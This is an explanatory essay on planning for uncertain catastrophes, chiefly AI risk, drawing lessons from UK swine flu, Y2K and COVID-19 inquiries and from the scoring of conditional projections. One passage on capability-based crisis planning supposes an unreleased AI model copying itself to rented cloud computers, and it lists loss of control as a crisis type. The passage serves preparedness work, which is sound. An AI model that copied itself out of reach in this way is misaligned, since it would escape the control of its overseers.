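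Planners who can put rough limits on the probability of danger can keep some of the caution and avoid the worst of these problems. Suppose they agree only that it is between 1% and 15%, and they compare expected losses across that range. Preparing would lose at most 27 more than the best option, and halting at most 43 more, so they should prepare. If the upper limit is 30%, preparing could lose 102 more, so they should halt. The better choice changes from preparing to halting at an upper limit of about 18%. Using minimax regret over the two worlds without any probabilities is therefore defensible only for people who can't rule out even a high probability of danger. Few people who comment on AI are that uncertain, and those who can set limits on the probability should use them.

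### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a more elaborate way to plan when people can't agree on probabilities. Planners start with a possible plan and search for futures in which it would fail, whereas they would usually predict what will happen and then choose the best response. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes this as stress-testing strategies against many plausible futures and argues that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast.

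RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* divides the method into four steps, which planners repeat until they settle on a strategy. The government in the earlier example could follow these steps.

In the first step, the people involved agree on the options and on what they are unsure about. Suppose they keep the same three options but can't agree on three numbers. The probability of danger might be 1%, 5% or 20%. Preparation might prevent 10%, 50% or 90% of the damage. A halt might cost 20, 50 or 200.

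In the second step, they calculate how each option performs in each of the 27 combinations, or possible futures. Real studies use computer models and often run thousands or millions of cases, according to *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*. In this example, an option counts as acceptable in a given future if its expected loss is within 20 units of the best option's.

| Option | Futures in which it is acceptable (out of 27) |
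|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 |
| Prepare | 22 |
| Halt | 13 |

In the third step, called scenario discovery, they look for what the failures have in common. Preparing fails in five futures. In four of them, the danger has a 20% probability, preparation prevents half the damage or less, and a halt costs 50 or less. Preparing fails in every future that meets these three conditions. So it fails mainly when the danger is likely, preparations are weak, and a halt would have cost little.

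The planners can then return to the first step and look for an option without that weakness. For example, they could prepare now and also fund tests that would reveal the danger early enough to halt. In the fourth step, they compare the options and decide whether the extra protection is worth its price.

The method gives people who disagree about the danger a more productive question to argue about. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept that preparing fails under those conditions, and both may want to know how well the preparations work. Planners also learn that this is the uncertainty that matters, because if preparation prevents 90% of the damage, preparing is acceptable in all nine futures, whatever the danger and the cost of a halt.

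The count of 22 in 27 is not the probability that preparing is a good choice, because the planners chose the 27 futures and nobody said they were equally likely. If an optimist added three more probabilities of danger, all below 1%, there would be 54 futures, and doing nothing would be acceptable in 39 of them. Its share would rise from 44% to 72% even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. Someone eventually has to judge whether the futures in which the plan fails are likely enough to be worth paying to avoid.

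RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) reports that RAND uses the method for water supplies, energy and coasts. A water planner may not know how much rain will fall in 2050, but she has a good model of how a reservoir empties. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. A computer can still try many values for the unknown numbers, but the results are only as good as the assumptions about how the catastrophe would happen.

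### Scenarios for advanced AI

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AGI, advising policymakers to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Under this approach, planners should choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle, and concentrate on those for which preparation is inadequate. They want government agencies to plan for AGI, including its arrival within a few years, as they would for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001.

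A common claim is that preparing too little for AGI would be worse than preparing too much. One reason to believe it is that a government caught unprepared could face dangerous systems without safeguards and have to improvise its regulations. Another is that early spending on technical experts and on ways to test AI systems would still be useful even if AGI didn't arrive until 2050.

One argument against it is that money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems. Hasty regulation may also favour large companies over small ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone knowing it was abandoned. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and arrive late. Sarma and colleagues add that people could use the claim to defend almost any level of precautionary spending by pointing to an extreme enough risk. In terms of the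 earlier table, they are warning that the true cost of preparing may be well above 2, and that of a halt well above 50.

One answer is to favour measures that are useful in every scenario, such as building expertise, testing and monitoring trends, over measures that depend on a particular timeline. For example, strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

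This is sensible advice, but it doesn't help with the hardest choices. If a testing programme would pay for itself even in the safe world, the government should fund it whatever the probability of danger, and no forecast of catastrophe is needed. A forecast matters most for measures that would be wasteful if it were wrong, and scenarios alone can't show whether those are worthwhile. Deciding which scenarios are "plausible" also involves probability, because planners who leave one out as implausible have judged that its probability falls below some threshold, even if they never state the threshold.

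On security, Sarma and colleagues say that governments should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do, without waiting for companies to release them, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They argue that being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building a testing programme too early. This is a good argument for preparing, but not for a halt.

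They would reassess a plan if, for example, AI systems completed software projects of several weeks on their own. But they are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because people find it hard to define thresholds in advance and dispute their importance once they are crossed. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and achieved top scores on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. If-then commitments are based on the opposite view, that developers should decide on the response beforehand. The flexible approach has a weakness too, because planners can explain away a crossed threshold if it leads only to a discussion.

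People who write scenarios can also slip into forecasting without noticing. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, presents five scenarios for testing policies. They differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one organisation or several control it. CFG says it chose them for variety as well as plausibility. But one of its main conclusions is that scenarios without major disruption are unlikely. That is a forecast, and although it may be true, five scenarios chosen partly for variety can't be the evidence for it.

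### What a government would need to be able to do

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, so they can easily miss a danger whose likelihood nobody can estimate. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is happening with AI. It reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public risk register, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The paper cites a 2018 article and a 2021 House of Lords report for these limits, so the current rules may differ.

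The time limit would probably matter more than the minimum likelihood. The minimum of 1 in 100,000 is 400 times lower than the 0.4% at which preparing became worthwhile in the earlier example, so it would exclude few risks worth preparing for at those costs. But a two-year limit would exclude a disaster that officials expected in the third year, however likely, even if preparing for it took five years.

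Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments start from what they would have to do in a crisis. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. They can do this without knowing how likely the event is, and if nobody has that power, they have found a gap in their preparations.

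Choosing the scenarios is difficult because a lopsided set leads to lopsided preparations. Of 15 scenarios that US officials once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by deciding in advance how their scenarios will differ. They choose three yes-or-no questions for each of four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each combination. If several fit, they take the most severe.

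They then list 65 government capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each scenario, a rater answers three questions about a capability:

- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government provide it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Finally, a government chooses a decision rule and counts how often each capability passes it.

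| Decision rule | When a capability passes |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The scenario calls for it, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Its effectiveness is 3 and its side effects are at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are 1 |
| Load-bearing | Its effectiveness is at least 2 and the response fails without it |
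| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

So far this is only a pilot. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and gave each capability at most two ratings. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. They suggest that if a full study confirmed this, a government could start on these two before agreeing on how likely the danger is or how much risk to accept.

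Four of the five rules require an effectiveness of at least 2, so they were likely to favour similar capabilities, and their agreement is less significant than it looks. The stricter decisive-only rule produced a different order, with mobilising institutions passing in only 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system passing in 32%. A government that doubts whether better coordination would stop a disaster would therefore have different priorities.

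More worryingly, the response in some of the scenarios where people lose control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and the researchers judged that a government could improvise very few of them. If so, a government that paid for only six of the twelve might get no protection at all. The earlier table was based on the assumption that preparing halves the damage, which could be badly wrong if the preparations work only as a complete set. But the study covered only 13 capabilities and had few raters, so it is too early to plan around this possibility without investigating it further.

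Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. They chose not to weight the scenarios by likelihood, but they call this "a stance and not neutrality", because the mix of scenarios then acts as a hidden set of weights. The method ranks priorities but doesn't indicate how much to spend or when to act. A finance minister deciding whether to spend £10 million or £10 billion on the top priority would still need some idea of how likely the crisis is.

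### Putting the probabilities back

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting that figure from insurance underwriters, who estimate risks so that insurers can price them. One group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would then combine the estimates with what people know about past disasters, publish the result, and commission another story.

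The basic calculation multiplies the yearly rate of an event by its average cost. If underwriters think an imagined attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost £10 billion, it adds £100 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who considers only past disasters would leave out the whole amount. A government could use such a figure to set a budget if it also had an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk.

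Carpenter and colleagues take inspiration from a US terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, officials asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but the insurers could estimate the damage because they knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area. The officials did not ask for the probability of an attack, so the exercise is a good precedent for estimating the cost of an imagined disaster but not its likelihood, which is the main point of dispute about AI.

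The proposal also includes a mathematical model in which analysts who don't speculate underestimate the risk. But the model measures the analysts' error against the underwriters' estimates. Where it allows for mistakes in the underwriters' estimates of losses, it assumes that those mistakes average out to zero. The model can therefore show how much risk an analyst would miss if the underwriters were right, but not whether they are.

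Carpenter and colleagues call an event a "red line" if its expected loss is large enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI. They also consider what happens if the underwriters are wrong. If the underwriters are as frightened by a story as its writers were, their estimates could lead to a ban that a less imaginative analyst's estimates would not have. If they are good at recognising far-fetched stories, they will give those a probability close to zero and calm people down. This is why the proposal keeps the underwriters separate from the writers. But underwriters usually improve by comparing their estimates with later insurance claims, and nobody has yet made a claim for an AI catastrophe.

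Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators not to adopt the strictest policy just because someone has imagined a world-ending disaster. They argue that any exercise in imagining such a disaster should also consider how people would respond to it. This is a reasonable objection to choosing a halt by minimax regret, under which a single terrible scenario can determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

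The underwriters' estimates could be useful without being very precise. If a dozen underwriters worked independently and all put the chance of the dangerous world between 1% and 5%, the government in the earlier example could prepare and reject a halt for now. If their estimates ranged from 1% to 30%, the government should still at least prepare, but it would have no agreed answer on whether to halt.

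## What official inquiries found about warnings that did not come true

When a government prepares for a disaster that never arrives, people usually ask whether it wasted money. In the UK, official inquiries examined the planning for two pandemics, swine flu in 2009 and COVID-19 from 2020. Swine flu killed far fewer people than the government's worst-case figure. COVID-19 killed many people, but fewer than the best-known projection of what would happen if nobody acted. The Y2K computer bug caused little disruption, and people still disagree about why.

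### Swine flu

In April 2009, a new strain of influenza began spreading from Mexico. The UK already had a pandemic plan, designed for a much deadlier virus. Its upper planning assumption was 750,000 deaths, the result if half of 60 million people fall ill and 2.5% of those die.

On 16 July, the government released planning assumptions for the strain that had arrived. It told the National Health Service to prepare for 30% of the population to fall ill and for between 0.1% and 0.35% of those people to die. At the top of that range, about 65,000 people would die. Sir Liam Donaldson, the Chief Medical Officer for England, called this a "reasonable worst case scenario", not a prediction, and said it was too early to give even a rough figure for the likely number of deaths.

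The next day, the *Independent* ran the story under the headline *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* (Laurance, 2009). The headline was literally true, and Laurance gave Donaldson's caveat in the second paragraph, but anyone who read only the headline would have remembered just the number. Dame Deirdre Hine, who led the official review of the UK's response, wrote in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010) that some journalists reported the figure responsibly, but the public still got the impression that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths.

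By 18 March 2010, the UK had recorded 457 deaths. The worst case was 142 times as high, which can be excused because it was presented as a worst case. The same excuse does not cover the bottom of the July range, which Laurance gives as 19,000 deaths and which was more than 40 times too high.

The main problem was that nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. A fatality rate is deaths divided by infections. If doctors know of 1,000 cases and 10 deaths, the rate appears to be 1%, but if another 9,000 people had the virus without noticing, it is really 0.1%. The early calculations were extremely difficult because, as Hine found, many infected people had no symptoms and many others were already immune to similar strains.

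The virus killed 457 people, not 65,000, mainly because it was much milder than officials had feared. The preparedness paradox, in which successful preparations make a good warning look like a false alarm, explains little of the gap. Countermeasures would have had to prevent more than 99% of the deaths to account for it, and vaccination didn't begin until 21 October, after the first wave. Many of the people Hine interviewed thought that earlier efforts to contain the virus had slowed it, but she concluded that nobody could prove this.

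The 65,000 figure also influenced spending less than its fame suggests. On 17 June, a month before the government published the figure, ministers followed a 2007 strategy and confirmed that they would buy enough vaccine for the whole population. The UK ordered 90 million doses from one manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, under a contract with no break clause, and later negotiated the delivery down to just under 35 million. The figure did affect local plans for handling extra deaths. By August, every region of England and Wales had a plan that could cope with 65,000.

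Hine judged the overall response "proportionate and effective" but was more critical of how officials had produced and presented the worst case. They had chosen a pessimistic value for each part of the calculation, and some of her interviewees said that this made the combined result vanishingly unlikely. For example, if three independent quantities each have a one in ten chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all three are that bad is one in a thousand. Hine thought the word "reasonable" in "reasonable worst case" suggested something much more likely, and she recommended that health departments reconsider the phrase, which the government still uses in 2026.

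Hine also criticised officials for publishing the worst case without a best estimate. After the first wave, the government's modellers had enough data to forecast the second very accurately, but the government never used those forecasts in public. People heard that as many as 65,000 could die, while most of the patients they knew recovered within days. Hine warned that this could have damaged trust and recommended publishing best estimates regularly.

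Several contributors also told Hine that it was hard to switch from a plan for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. She recommended that ministers in a future pandemic choose deliberately between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome while watching for signs that they should change course.

Whether the money was well spent depends partly on the probability of the worst case, which officials did not publish alongside it. Hine put the cost of the response at about £587 million, excluding some costs outside England. Assuming the response would have prevented half of the 65,000 deaths in the worst case, and that preventing a death is worth £1 million, it was worth its cost if the worst case had a probability above 1.8%. If the probability was one in a thousand, the worst case alone could not justify the spending, although the chance of a moderately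 bad pandemic might have. Hine considered the preparations good value because vaccines are cheap compared with the lives they save. That is plausible for a severe pandemic, but it does not settle how much a government should spend when a severe one is unlikely.

Hine's review was received fairly well. The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington thought she had got it "just about right". Pennington (2010), in *The Swine Flu Review*, highlighted her criticism of early modelling, which relied on poor data and which ministers lacked the technical skills to challenge. He doubted that the better early predictions she called for would be easy to achieve, since virologists had worked on the problem for more than fifty years. A commenter on his post was more suspicious, and cited a report in the medical journal BMJ about drug-company funding for scientists who advised the World Health Organization. Hine's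 terms of reference covered only the UK's domestic response.

A better reason for caution is that she had three months and relied heavily on people who had run the response, advised on it, supplied it or reported on it. They were well placed to tell her what officials knew and when, but less likely to say that much of their own work had been unnecessary.

### Y2K

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A pension program might calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Programmers warned that systems would fail at the turn of the century unless somebody repaired them, and the most alarming warnings were of general chaos.

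Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. A blog post, Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, roughly estimates global spending at hundreds of billions of dollars, including perhaps $100 billion in the United States. There was no mass shutdown on 1 January 2000. Faults affected credit card processing, petrol pumps, weather reporting and nuclear power production, but most were minor.

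Sceptics point out that many developing countries did little to prepare for the Y2K bug and did not descend into chaos either. If unrepaired computers were bound to bring a country to a standstill, this should have happened in some of these countries. Their experience is therefore good evidence against the most extreme warnings.

It is weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary elsewhere. A country that kept its pension records on paper had less to lose, which may be why it spent less. Some countries may also have benefited from repairs that others paid for. If an American company fixed its accounting software and sent the new version to customers abroad, the cost would count as American spending, and those customers would look unprepared even though their software worked.

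Comparing similar firms in one country would avoid some of these problems. Imagine two banks that use the same software. One spends £1 million fixing the program that calculates interest and another £9 million checking its lifts, telephones and coffee machines. The other spends only the £1 million on the interest program, and both open normally in January. This suggests that the £9 million was wasted, but it doesn't show what would have happened if neither bank had fixed the interest program. The warning could have been right about the bug even if consultants sold their clients far more work than they needed, and Unintended Consequences suggests that something like this may have happened.

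An individual firm could test for failures more directly by copying a system, setting the copy's clock to 1 January 2000 and seeing what broke. A bank that kept the results would know which failures it had prevented, whatever happened in other countries. Health ministries have no equivalent test for how many people a pandemic would kill. Closed tests of AI systems fall somewhere in between, because they can show how a system behaves but may leave out the people and institutions that would determine how much harm it did outside the test.

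### COVID-19 and Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which projected deaths from COVID-19 under different policies. *Report 9* estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain, and 2.2 million in the United States, if governments took no control measures and people didn't change their behaviour. The model assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infections would be fatal. On those assumptions, 81% of the population would catch the virus.

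Ferguson and colleagues explicitly described the absence of control measures and behavioural change as "(unlikely)", and wrote elsewhere in the report that people would very probably become more cautious even without government orders. The report's most famous number was therefore an estimate of deaths in a scenario they did not expect, though they confused matters by writing that they "would predict" those deaths in an unmitigated epidemic.

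*Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* compared two policies, mitigation and suppression. Under the best version of mitigation, people with symptoms would isolate, their households would quarantine, and people over 70 would reduce their contacts. This would halve deaths, but hundreds of thousands of people would still die, and demand for critical care beds would peak at eight times the available surge capacity. Suppression meant reducing everyone's contacts enough to make the epidemic shrink. The report includes suppression simulations in which deaths fall from 510,000 to between 34,000 and 98,000. Ferguson and colleagues preferred suppression for countries that could achieve it, but warned that it would cause enormous social and economic harm.

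The UK government advised people to reduce their contacts that same day and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. Later that month, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths in the UK were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. This forecast assumed that restrictions were in place, and he had not withdrawn the earlier figure of 510,000. Some people claimed that he had "backtracked", but the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) found that his team had apparently raised its estimate of how easily the virus spread.

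Ferguson's reassuring forecast, unlike his first, could be tested because the restrictions did come into force. It was far too low, which makes it the better example of a failed forecast. Figures that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published imply about 48,000 deaths in England alone by 1 July 2020. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* puts the UK's toll for the whole pandemic at 230,000.

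The toll of 230,000 deaths does not refute Imperial's projection of 510,000, because the projection's condition was never met. The critics' better argument is that lockdowns made little difference. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. If that figure held for the UK and nothing else had changed, about 237,000 people would have died without a lockdown, less than half of Imperial's projection.

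Even without a lockdown, many people would have stayed at home as hospitals filled up, and the government might have kept its milder restrictions. Lockdowns may therefore have prevented few extra deaths, even if 510,000 people would have died had everyone carried on as normal.

This defence of Report 9 reveals a different weakness, which is that an accurate forecast can still mislead a minister deciding whether to order a lockdown. The minister should compare a lockdown with what people would do without one. Suppose 510,000 people would die if nobody changed their behaviour, 250,000 if people were cautious of their own accord, and 200,000 under a lockdown. The lockdown would save 50,000 lives, but a minister who compared it with the first figure would think it saved 310,000. It therefore matters whether a warning about what will happen "if nobody acts" assumes that the public does nothing,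 or only that the government does nothing.

A team at Imperial later estimated the effect of lockdowns and other measures across Europe, and its results supported Imperial's side of the argument (Wighton, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*). This only weakly supports Report 9, since the research came from the same institution and also relied on a model of what would have happened without the measures. Measuring the assumptions separately would be a better check. For example, Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the fatality rate, and researchers could estimate the true rate from blood tests and death records even though no country had let the virus spread unchecked.

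### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK was "ill prepared" for a pandemic, though many experts had believed before COVID-19 that it was among the best-prepared countries. The *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) attributes much of this failure to the choice of planning scenarios. The government's risk assessments included only two scenarios for human infectious diseases: an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of a new disease.

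| Year of assessment | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the new-disease scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The influenza scenario was a reasonable guide to the size of the threat. Its 750,000 deaths are fairly close to Imperial's figure of 510,000 for COVID-19, both without countermeasures. Yet Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", because planners had misjudged what they would need to do.

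One cause was that the worst-case figure left out the government's response. *Pandemic Influenza*, the influenza entry in the 2016 risk assessment, explains that the response was omitted because the effect of countermeasures would depend on the virus. That is a sensible way to describe a danger, but planners treated mass illness as inevitable and concentrated on coping with it rather than preventing it.

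Matt Hancock, health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine". Sir Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, partly agreed. He said officials had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic on that scale, but that they also needed a practical plan in case everything else failed.

The smaller scenario, with 2,000 cases, did include prevention. Officials modelled it on the 2002–03 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a different coronavirus, and assumed that tracing patients' contacts would bring it under control. The scenario with more than 30 million cases therefore did not include contact tracing. When a coronavirus did cause a pandemic, the UK had no testing and tracing system that it could expand quickly enough.

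Nobody had properly assessed the risks of a lockdown either. In 2022, a government board noted that the economy had shrunk by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and that the official risk assessments still did not fully cover such measures. If a scenario leaves out the response, planners cannot use it to assess the harm that the response might do.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, defended the use of so few scenarios. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, that the system relied on capabilities officials could adapt quickly, and that her unit lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* nevertheless calls for a wider range.

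Hammond was right that scenarios take time, but the UK didn't need dozens. Ten influenza scenarios with different death tolls might have changed very little, whereas one scenario in which contact tracing could slow the pandemic would have led planners to ask how to trace contacts on a large scale. Another scenario is most useful when it would lead planners to prepare something different. The yes-or-no questions that Mengesha and colleagues use for AI crises are based on the same reasoning.

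Hallett also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's methods in 2021, that likelihood should carry less weight in prioritising risks. This would help officials notice severe dangers they had dismissed as improbable. But ignoring likelihood altogether, like using minimax regret, could justify a costly response to a one-in-a-million danger.

The swine flu pandemic a decade earlier had given the government a chance to reconsider its planning. Hine had been asked only about influenza, and none of her 28 recommendations dealt with other diseases. In 2011, the government adopted a new pandemic strategy that again covered only influenza. It was still the UK's only pandemic strategy in 2020, and Hallett found that officials virtually abandoned it the first time they had to use it in a pandemic.

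### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Hine reviewed the UK's planning after a mild pandemic and described it as well developed. She wrote that she was aware of her responsibility to "use hindsight sparingly". Hallett, reporting after a deadly pandemic, concluded that the planning had failed the UK's citizens. She was judging later plans against a different virus, but those plans had developed from the ones Hine praised. The outcomes very probably influenced the verdicts.

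One safeguard against hindsight is to look for objections that people wrote down before the event. Hallett found several. In October 2013, Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but less consistently for preventing them. He raised the point twice more in 2014.

The evidence that officials should have planned for a coronavirus pandemic is weaker. Hallett argues that SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome, a later coronavirus disease, made one foreseeable. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had also cautioned in 2013 that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak like SARS. But Hallett accepts that experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest threat, and the engineers' advice to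 use several scenarios for each risk came in 2021, after the pandemic had begun. Leaving out the coronavirus scenario was a more understandable mistake than neglecting prevention.

Inquiries are most useful when the answer lies in documents rather than in data such as death tolls. From 2008 to 2019, the government repeatedly stated in its risk assessments that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett's Inquiry, which could compel people to hand over evidence, asked for the plan but never received one, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

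An inquiry cannot observe what would have happened under another policy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the lockdown of March 2020. It also concludes that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and gives a modelled estimate that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. The full report's executive summary makes the stronger claim that modelling had "established" this.

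In February 2026, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two longstanding critics of lockdowns, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculation as fact, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). The UK's statistics regulator also complained. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded that the word "established" was too definitive, but pointed out that the main report used more cautious words. He added that the academic paper behind the estimate had not made clear whether it allowed for the voluntary restrictions of the week before lockdown. The same question about the comparison had caused problems with Report 9.

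Comparisons between countries have not settled whether lockdowns reduced deaths. UnHerd quotes a study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. But a government may lock down early because it expects a severe epidemic, so early action could coincide with high deaths even if the lockdown worked. As with Y2K, the countries that acted differently also differed in other ways.

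Connah said the Inquiry's broader finding rested on all the evidence it had heard, including a consensus that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. That is a fair defence of the view that acting sooner would have saved lives, but it gives much less support to the figure of 23,000, because witnesses can agree that a delay was deadly without knowing how many people it killed.

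## How conditional projections are scored after the event

Suppose the hydrologist's river peaked at 4.6 metres. Nobody can check her claim that the high street would probably flood if the river passed five metres. But she based it on a model, which combines a map of ground heights with a formula for how water spreads. Anyone who has the model can enter 4.6 metres and see which fields should have flooded. If the model shows the cricket pitch under water and the pitch stayed dry, something is wrong with the model.

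An evaluator can use this idea to separate two errors. Write M(assumed) for the model's output under the conditions that the modeller assumed, and M(actual) for its output under the conditions that occurred. Then

projection − outcome = [M(assumed) − M(actual)] + [M(actual) − outcome]

The first bracket is the error in the conditions, and the second is the error in the model.

For example, a team projects 1,000 hospital admissions if 70% of people get vaccinated. In fact 80% do, and hospitals admit 900 people. The projection was only 100 too high, but this was partly luck. When the team reruns the model with 80% vaccination, it gives 800 admissions, so the wrong assumption added 200 to the projection and the model's own error took away 100.

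Someone who makes an unconditional forecast is responsible for both errors, while someone who makes a projection is responsible mainly for the second. She can still deserve criticism for choosing conditions that were never likely to be useful.

### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these errors for the projections that the Hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each of the 14 published rounds, between four and nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 3 to 12 months.

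Every round had four scenarios. In all but the first round, the organisers built them by taking two uncertain quantities and setting each at two levels. A round about vaccination and a new variant might look like this:

| | Variant spreads a little faster | Variant spreads much faster |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of people get vaccinated | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| 70% of people get vaccinated | Scenario C | Scenario D |

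The organisers usually wanted each pair of levels to bracket the truth, as 70% and 80% would if the real figure was 76%. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 quantities against later data, and the scenarios had bracketed 14 of them. Most of the nine they couldn't check concerned restrictions on daily life or the properties of hypothetical variants, for which they lacked detailed enough data. So they couldn't check how far people had complied with public health measures, which people often argue about afterwards.

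To isolate the error in the models, the evaluators looked for the scenario closest to what happened. They first discarded every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which removed 79 of 400 projected weeks. They then compared the remaining assumptions with the data. If 78% of people had got vaccinated, for instance, they would keep scenarios A and B and drop C and D. When they couldn't tell from the data which of two scenarios was closer, they kept both and weighted them equally. They kept about 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

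The evaluators chose scenarios by their assumptions, without considering how well projected deaths matched actual deaths. This is essential because picking the best-fitting of four projections will make almost any model look good.

The evaluators scored the projections in two ways. The first was coverage. A team that gives a 95% interval for next month's deaths is claiming a 95% chance that the true number will fall inside it, so over many projections, about 95% of outcomes should fall inside their intervals.

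A team could achieve high coverage by making its intervals enormous, so the second score also penalises width. For a single 95% interval, it is

score = width + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Lower scores are better. Suppose a team gives an interval of 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and 2,100 people die. Its score is the width of the interval, 1,000, plus 40 times the 100 deaths by which it missed, for a total of 5,000. A more cautious team that gave 500 to 3,000 would score 2,500, the width of its interval. If 1,500 people had died instead, the first team would have scored 1,000 and the cautious team still 2,500. The full score combines 11 intervals of different widths with the error in the median.

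Howerton and colleagues used this score to compare the Hub's combined projection with a naive model that held numbers at their current level, and with forecasts that a sister project had made only four weeks before each date.

| Result for the closest scenarios | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the Hub's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
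| Hub's score divided by the naive model's | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's score divided by the four-week forecast's | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Howerton and colleagues describe the Hub's coverage as "near target levels", which is generous, because about 20% of outcomes fell outside intervals that should have missed only 5%. Combining the models still helped a great deal, since outcomes fell outside a typical single team's 95% interval more than half the time.

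The Hub easily beat the naive model, but that is a low standard for a group of experts. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, which is understandable because those usually had much more recent data. However, the evaluators had used hindsight to choose the Hub scenarios closest to what happened, an advantage the four-week forecasts didn't have.

A hospital manager may care most about whether admissions are about to rise. The Hub's median projection was right about whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It correctly projected only 24% of the increases and projected a decrease for another 23%.

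Both errors occurred with the Delta variant. The Hub's scenarios up to the fifth round did not include it, so their conditions no longer held once it became dominant in June 2021. The sixth and seventh rounds included Delta, and the range they assumed for how easily it spread contained the actual value, but the projections still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. These rounds had the worst scores of any period, but they correctly projected that cases would probably surge again, so they may still have been useful.

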